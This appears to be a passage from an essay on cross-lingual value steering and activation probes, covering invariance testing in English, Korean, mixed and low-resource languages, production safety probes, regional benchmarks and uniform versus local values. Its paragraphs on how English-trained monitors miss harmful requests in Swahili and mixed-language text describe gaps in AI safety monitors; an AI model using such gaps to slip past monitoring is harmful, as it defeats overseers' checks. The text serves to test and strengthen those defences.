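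Invariance between English and Korean does not guarantee invariance for text that mixes them. *Safety Targeted Embedding Exploit via Refinement* (2026) argues that safety training based on English covers mixed-language text poorly. A value test should therefore include a third version of each item, written by bilingual people in the mixture they use. If the slope is 0.50 in English, 0.35 in Korean and 0.20 in the mixed version, no average of the English and Korean settings will be right for mixed text. Until such a test exists, the developer can keep one strength for a whole conversation and choose the lower of the two single-language strengths when the language is unclear. Using a mean direction with a single strength avoids switching between settings, but it needs the same test.

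Many low-resource languages have no validated value questionnaire, and translating an English one is only a first step. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared literal translations of harmful prompts with versions adapted to local culture. Within a language, models represented the two kinds of prompt similarly, but both were only weakly connected to the pattern that marks harmful requests in English. This evidence is correlational, but if it holds up, better wording alone will not make an English safety direction work in these languages, and developers will need tests designed in the language itself.

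A small test by native speakers is affordable and much better than nothing. Suppose speakers of Igala compare 100 pairs of answers, one steered and one not, without knowing which is which, and pick the steered answer as more caring in 65. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 56 to 74 per cent, so steering probably moves answers in the intended direction, but the result is too imprecise to set a strength or a threshold. It also doesn't show whether steering raised deference, so the speakers should judge at least one neighbouring value and one opposing value. If even this test is impossible, the developer has no basis for saying that the setting works in Igala.

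### Monitors in products and the role of public bodies

There is direct evidence that products use one kind of activation-based method, monitors, which read a model's activity without changing it. Most monitors use probes, small classifiers that take activations as input. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) thanks a team at Google in its acknowledgements for "adding probes to production Gemini deployments". *Undercurrent* (2026) presents software whose design is based on experience running probes on live traffic. One of the software's aims is to let a probe stop a request before the model produces its next token.

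Other published work is closer to development. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic trained a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 and combined it with separate classifier models. The paper suggests that such probes could serve as the first stage of a defence. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports on probes for cyber misuse and leaves open whether they transfer to other deployed systems. None of this is evidence that the same companies steer values in their products, and wide use of probes is not a sign that value steering is ready.

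The scalar test is urgent for monitors because a probe usually acts when its score passes a threshold, and a threshold set on English text can misclassify ordinary answers in other languages. Combining detectors may not solve this. Anthropic found that a probe and a separate classifier made more independent errors than two classifiers did. If each detector misses 10 per cent of harmful requests and their errors are independent, only 1 per cent get past both. But if each misses 30 per cent in Swahili, and both miss the same requests because both were trained mainly on English, 30 per cent get past both. The developer therefore has to measure how far the errors overlap in each language.

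Regional regulation is another reason to test locally. *BabelSafe* (2026) used 17 regional AI regulatory sources to write 51,000 training and test items in 13 language settings, treating Canadian French separately from other French. It tests guardrails, the systems that screen a model's inputs and outputs. It argues that translating one general list of risks is not enough, because local regulation and norms define what counts as safe.

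*BabelSafe* is a research benchmark, and the existence of regional rules does not show that any regulator requires developers to test in each language. Its 13 settings include Dutch, Korean and Turkish but not Swahili, Bengali or Hindi, so a developer who tests only where a benchmark of local rules exists will leave out many of the speakers for whom English directions are least reliable.

### The same behaviour everywhere or the same value expressed locally

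Even with perfect tests, developers would still have to decide what they want steering to do. Suppose two women, one in Chicago and one in Seoul, ask whether to accept a job far from their ageing parents. A developer who wants uniform behaviour would have the model give both the same advice if their circumstances are the same. Another developer might want the model to apply the same value according to local norms, and so let it give the parents more weight in Seoul, on the grounds that a daughter there is expected to do more to care for her family.

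If a model behaves uniformly across languages, nobody gets weaker protection because of the language they speak, and bilingual users cannot get a different verdict by switching languages. Yoo and colleagues ask whether training should encourage a more consistent assistant persona across languages for related reasons. But uniform behaviour has to follow somebody's standard. If the steering direction and thresholds come from English text, Korean users may be treated equally, but by a standard that no Korean speaker helped to set.

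Local expression avoids imposing one standard, and Han and colleagues suggest that value directions could help developers adapt models to different cultural contexts without retraining. But it is hard to decide who speaks for a culture. The woman in Seoul may be asking because she disagrees with what her family expects, and the woman in Chicago may be a Korean speaker who shares those expectations. A model that infers the answer from the language would fail both. Governments could also ask for more obedience in the name of local values.

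An invariance test informs this choice by separating the differences a developer intended from accidental ones. If steering has the same effect in both languages, the developer can make behaviour uniform and is responsible for any remaining difference. If it doesn't, the developer knows what to correct or defend. The test cannot establish which differences are wrong. For example, an item on obeying one's parents violates configural invariance if it measures conformity in one society and care in another, but a supporter of local expression may want the model to respect that difference. A model could also pass every test while applying an American idea of care in every language.

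The choice need not be the same for every behaviour. When someone asks for help with violence, the victim bears the harm whatever language the request is in, which is a strong reason to refuse in every language. Family advice mostly affects the person who asks and her relatives, so her circumstances and her own view of her duties should count for more than a worldwide standard or a national average. Developers should write down any differences they intend before testing, so that nobody can later excuse a failed test as cultural sensitivity.
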